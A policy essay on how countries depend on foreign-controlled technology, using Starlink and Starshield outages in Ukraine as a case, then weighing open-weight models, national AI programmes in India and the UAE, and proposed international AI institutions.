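Most governments have no leading AI company at home that they could take a stake in or whose offices their police could enter. Foreign investors can buy shares, as Saudi and Emirati investors have in xAI and OpenAI, but those companies are still subject to American law. The practical worry for most countries is that someone abroad will withdraw a service they can't replace. Ukraine has had this worry about Starlink since 2022, and journalists have documented its case unusually well.

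### Starlink in Ukraine

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for satellite internet, and within three months the army relied on it. Accounts of what Musk did that autumn conflict partly because they mix up two events, one of which concerned Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had shut off coverage there. He later corrected this, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had refused to switch it on for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk later said he refused because US sanctions barred service there without special permission (Snopes, 2023).

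The other event took place near Kherson around 30 September 2022. Three people told Reuters that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage while Ukrainian troops were advancing, according to Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and the troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though they took the town later. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

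Ukraine sometimes got what it wanted from SpaceX by asking. In January 2026 a Russian drone guided through Starlink flew over Kyiv's government district, and Ukrainian officials asked Musk to cut off Russian access. SpaceX wrote the software for a list of approved terminals in about a day, according to Babel's *The Atlantic* (2026), and Russian units lost much of their communications. *Countering russian drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, explains that the cabinet made the list compulsory. But only SpaceX could enforce it. A source familiar with the plan described the help as Musk's own political decision.

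On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's terminals for Starshield, SpaceX's military service, stopped working at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. Drones worth millions of dollars lost their connection and crashed. President Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries, and blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterms. Two US officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said it came from Musk, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*. Musk said that the military and the president make such decisions, the defence secretary said his department had given no directive, and Trump said he wanted to find out who was responsible. Musk admitted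 that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine used ordinary Starlink for drone strikes, according to International Business Times' *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*.

Ukrainian officials phoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and some threatened to block Trump's nominees. By 24 October connections worked again at more than 400 kilometres an hour, according to *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (The Indian Express, 2026). The political pressure may have worked, but less than two weeks later, in early November, the old limit returned over Russian-occupied territory. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained to European leaders, according to *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* (Jewett, 2026),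 but the limit was still in place later that month.

Ukraine couldn't switch supplier either. According to The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data*, Starlink's terminals use proprietary technology and can't connect to OneWeb, the closest European equivalent, and OneWeb's own terminals are too bulky and use too much power for much front-line work. The EU doesn't plan to launch the first satellites of its own constellation, IRIS², until 2029. Poland pays about $50 million a year for Starlink in Ukraine, but this didn't give it a say over the service.

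### Dependence on the company or on its home state?

If the White House gave the October order, SpaceX was a chokepoint of the kind Farrell and Newman describe, and Ukraine ultimately depended on the United States. If Musk acted alone, the US government could still correct him. A US government source told Hindustan Times, in *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, that part of the service returned only after the Pentagon sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance.

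Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said of the affair over Starlink in Ukraine, "We cannot direct a private company." Yet four months earlier the Commerce Department had got Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Forbidding a service is legally easier than compelling one, but the Pentagon buys Starshield under contract and can insist on what it paid for. Washington therefore seems to have been unwilling to direct SpaceX rather than unable to. It had reasons for reluctance even if it disliked the limit. *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (Alpert, 2026) reports that NASA needs SpaceX to carry its astronauts and that Musk spent $443 million helping Republicans in the midterms.

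Ukraine needed the cooperation of both, and either could cut the service and blame the other. In one respect this is worse than depending on only one, because a government that can't tell who made a decision doesn't know whom to bargain with.

Foreign users of American AI are in much the same position. In spring 2026 European officials waited for Anthropic to give them access to Mythos Preview, and in June an American order cut foreigners off from its successor. Alpert points out that a country could once buy an aircraft and fly it as it pleased, whereas much military technology now works like a subscription. Any AI model that runs on its maker's computers also works this way.

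### What one country can do

A government can make access to its market conditional, as the EU does through the AI Act, and smaller markets can do the same. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The threat of losing access works on a company that wants the country's customers. It would not have helped Ukraine, because a government can't keep a service running by threatening to ban it.

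A few countries control something that AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. None of these machines has gone to China, because the Dutch government let an export licence lapse in 2019. It did so under American pressure, and the machines contain American parts, which gives the United States its own legal power over their export. Using such power can also provoke retaliation. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chip maker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory and carmakers ran short of parts. Within two months, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

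Taiwan makes about nine in ten of the world's advanced chips, according to The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?* (2026). In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip sales to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office, and suspended them two days later. Limiting sales to the United States would be far riskier, since Taiwan counts on American help if China attacks.

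In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines allies pooling such assets in a joint project that combines Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these from the United States would at least slow an American project. But he doubts that the threat is credible, because the United States could respond by withdrawing military protection from Asia.

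Buying from several suppliers costs less than any of this. A government needs what Tran calls "retained option value", an alternative that it can still use, technically and under its contracts, after it has committed to one system. That means paying for a second system and having staff who know how to run it. A ministry that splits its work between OpenAI and Anthropic has some protection if one of them raises its prices or objects to a use, but none against an American export order that covers both.

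Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do protect against that, because nobody can recall a copy from a ministry's own computers. The best ones are some months behind the frontier, and they are Chinese, so users have to trust training they didn't see and hope that the developers keep publishing. A ministry also needs chips to run them, and Tran notes that even the owner of a data centre may depend on a supplier for software and updates. But that kind of dependence usually causes trouble over months, while Starshield failed in one night. For most public services, a model that is half a year old but can't be withdrawn is probably a better choice than the newest one, at least as a reserve. Cyber defence is an exception, since attackers may have something newer.

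### Building their own: India and the United Arab Emirates

In March 2024 India's cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for a five-year national AI programme. Anthropic now spends that much on computing and infrastructure in 12 days. India used a large part of the money to subsidise chips for start-ups and universities, and by late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 chips at less than a dollar an hour each. Even if each matched an H100, together they would provide 3 per cent of the computing power Anthropic was using at the time.

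The programme has still produced models. In May 2025 Sarvam, a start-up that the government had chosen to build a national model, released one adapted from a model by the French company Mistral. In February 2026 it presented two that it had trained from scratch, with a focus on Indian languages. These are far from the frontier, but India now has people who have trained a large model, and models to fall back on in languages that American companies may neglect.

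The United Arab Emirates has spent much more per person. The Contrarian puts its investment in the AI company G42 at tens of billions of dollars. In September 2023, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which was then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud using about 7 million chip-hours, which perhaps cost $14 million, at a guessed price of $2 an hour. Other open models soon overtook it, and the institute's next models were much smaller. In 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, which is built on a model from Alibaba.

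The United Arab Emirates has since put more effort into hosting American AI. In May 2025 it announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a large city uses, and OpenAI would be among the users. The chips need American export licences, and an earlier deal with Microsoft required the removal of Huawei equipment, according to The Contrarian. The Emirates will have far more compute on its soil than India, but the US government will have more influence over what happens to it.

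### Borrowed designs for joint institutions

Countries that can do little alone might do more together, and most proposals borrow from existing institutions. Belfield works out AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. Belfield also prefers a project modelled on the F-35 fighter to one modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

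| Model | Job of the AI version | Likely members | Hold over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Set safety standards, inspect the largest data centres, share the benefits of AI | The US and its allies, probably without China | National regulators enforce the standards, and inspectors check |
| NPT | Keep advanced chips from countries that don't meet the standards | Chip-making countries first, then their customers | A company in a country outside the agreement can't buy the chips |
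| CERN | Pool public money for a shared laboratory | Mostly European states | None, since it would be one more developer |
| F-35 | Train frontier models in one project | The US, its allies and the leading Western companies | The companies become partners, and their own frontier projects merge into it |

**An inspection agency.** Critics of the IAEA comparison object that AI is software, which inspectors can't count like uranium. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible buildings and chips that very few companies can make. He is right about the buildings. But an inspector can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, while a hall full of busy chips looks much the same whether they are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. One remote check he suggests, sending coded challenges to random chips, would show whether a chip was busy but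 not what it was doing.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects neither the United States nor China to agree to AI inspections. Washington sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and Beijing can't accept outsiders examining model weights and training. Companies may also resist, as American drug makers did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty to protect their trade secrets.

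Belfield's proposed treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's standards. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A chip register could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, and later chips might need a regularly renewed electronic permit to keep working. Countries would have a continuing reason to comply, because chips go out of date quickly and a country without new ones falls behind.

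The NPT, however, was a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would work towards disarmament. The chip agreement includes no equivalent promise from the leaders in AI. The United States might not qualify to join, because it has no compulsory federal regime for frontier AI that an agency could certify. Belfield also assumed in 2024 that American controls on chip exports would stay in place for the foreseeable future. The White House has since relaxed them, and a country that can buy chips without joining has little reason to join.

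Countries could share the cost of a frontier AI laboratory, much as twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 partly because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. An AI laboratory would need far more money. CERN's yearly budget of roughly $1.5 billion would cover Anthropic's computing for two weeks. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research modelled on CERN, but the pilot it launched in November 2025 had €107 million. CERN also publishes its results and has long worked with scientists from rival powers, which is possible because particle physics has little military use. A frontier AI laboratory would find it harder to be so open, because intelligence services around the world would target it.

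**An allied project.** Belfield's model for an allied AI project is the F-35 fighter jet, which American companies build and allied governments help pay for. Governments that contribute more get more access. He ranks private, national and allied AI projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. Several democracies would have to agree on how to use the models, so no single leader could easily misuse them.

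His argument from cost looks weaker now. He thought the biggest companies might be able to afford a computing cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but only by risking the whole company, and he suggested that governments could pool funding instead. Anthropic alone has now committed about $895 billion, so companies may not need the governments' money. AI companies also differ from Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 but can't sell it to anyone without Washington's approval. They have a vast civilian market that they would be reluctant to share. Nor is the F-35 a wholly encouraging precedent for allies, because its buyers own their aircraft but rely on the United States for software and spare parts. After Starshield, an ally would want to know whether the joint model would keep running if Washington disliked how the ally used it.

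### What exists

The institutions that governments have actually created are much weaker. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none. He was principal researcher for the UN body that produced the estimate, and he recalls that when governments met that September, there was little interest in anything ambitious and even less money for it.

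At that meeting they adopted the Global Digital Compact. In it, states commit to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but only "call on" companies to act. Even the states' commitments are political, so no court can enforce them. Chatham House repeats the criticism that a text which needs every government's consent ends up containing only what the least willing one will accept.

The UN panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI each year. It can't inspect companies, recommend particular policies or cover military AI. Despite these limits, the United States voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The panel could be useful to governments that have no experts of their own, if companies give it unpublished information.

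On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, so an agreement there would cover nearly all the home states of frontier developers. But G20 declarations aren't binding, and they need consensus, so Trump or Xi Jinping could remove any important provision.

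Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. This order seems wrong, because G20 principles would bind companies only through national laws, and Britain can pass one without other countries' consent. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would apply directly to the staff of a leading laboratory.

### Should companies have a seat?

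Bremmer and Suleyman would bring the companies into such bodies and have them sign what is agreed. The case for this is that the companies hold most of the information, and an agreement that only calls on them to behave well leaves out the people who make the decisions. A signature would also give regulators and courts a commitment to hold each company to.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments got sixteen AI companies to promise to publish policies on the most serious risks of their models. Many did, but OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened theirs under competitive pressure, and the governments had no way to object.

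A seat therefore risks giving companies standing without accountability. Governments can punish a state that breaks an agreement, and voters in a democracy can replace its leaders, but nobody at the table could replace Mark Zuckerberg. Bronwen Maddox, the director of Chatham House, notes that states are politically answerable for many decisions now made in boardrooms. A company could therefore help write a rule and leave governments to take the blame if the rule failed. Company seats would also increase American influence. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had one, American interests would have seven seats and Kenya one. Bremmer and Suleyman meet part of the objection by denying companies the rights of states, but a company that knows more than anyone else present can have influence without a vote.

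The International Labour Organization has included employers in treaty-making since 1919. Each member country sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and all four vote separately. This gives business a say alongside people with other interests, but only states can ratify the resulting treaties. An AI body could similarly let companies speak and sign agreements if they hand over test results and answer questions. Its members would also have to agree beforehand to close their markets to any company that broke its commitments. Without such a penalty, meeting Musk in such a body in October would have given Ukraine no more leverage over him than it had by telephone.
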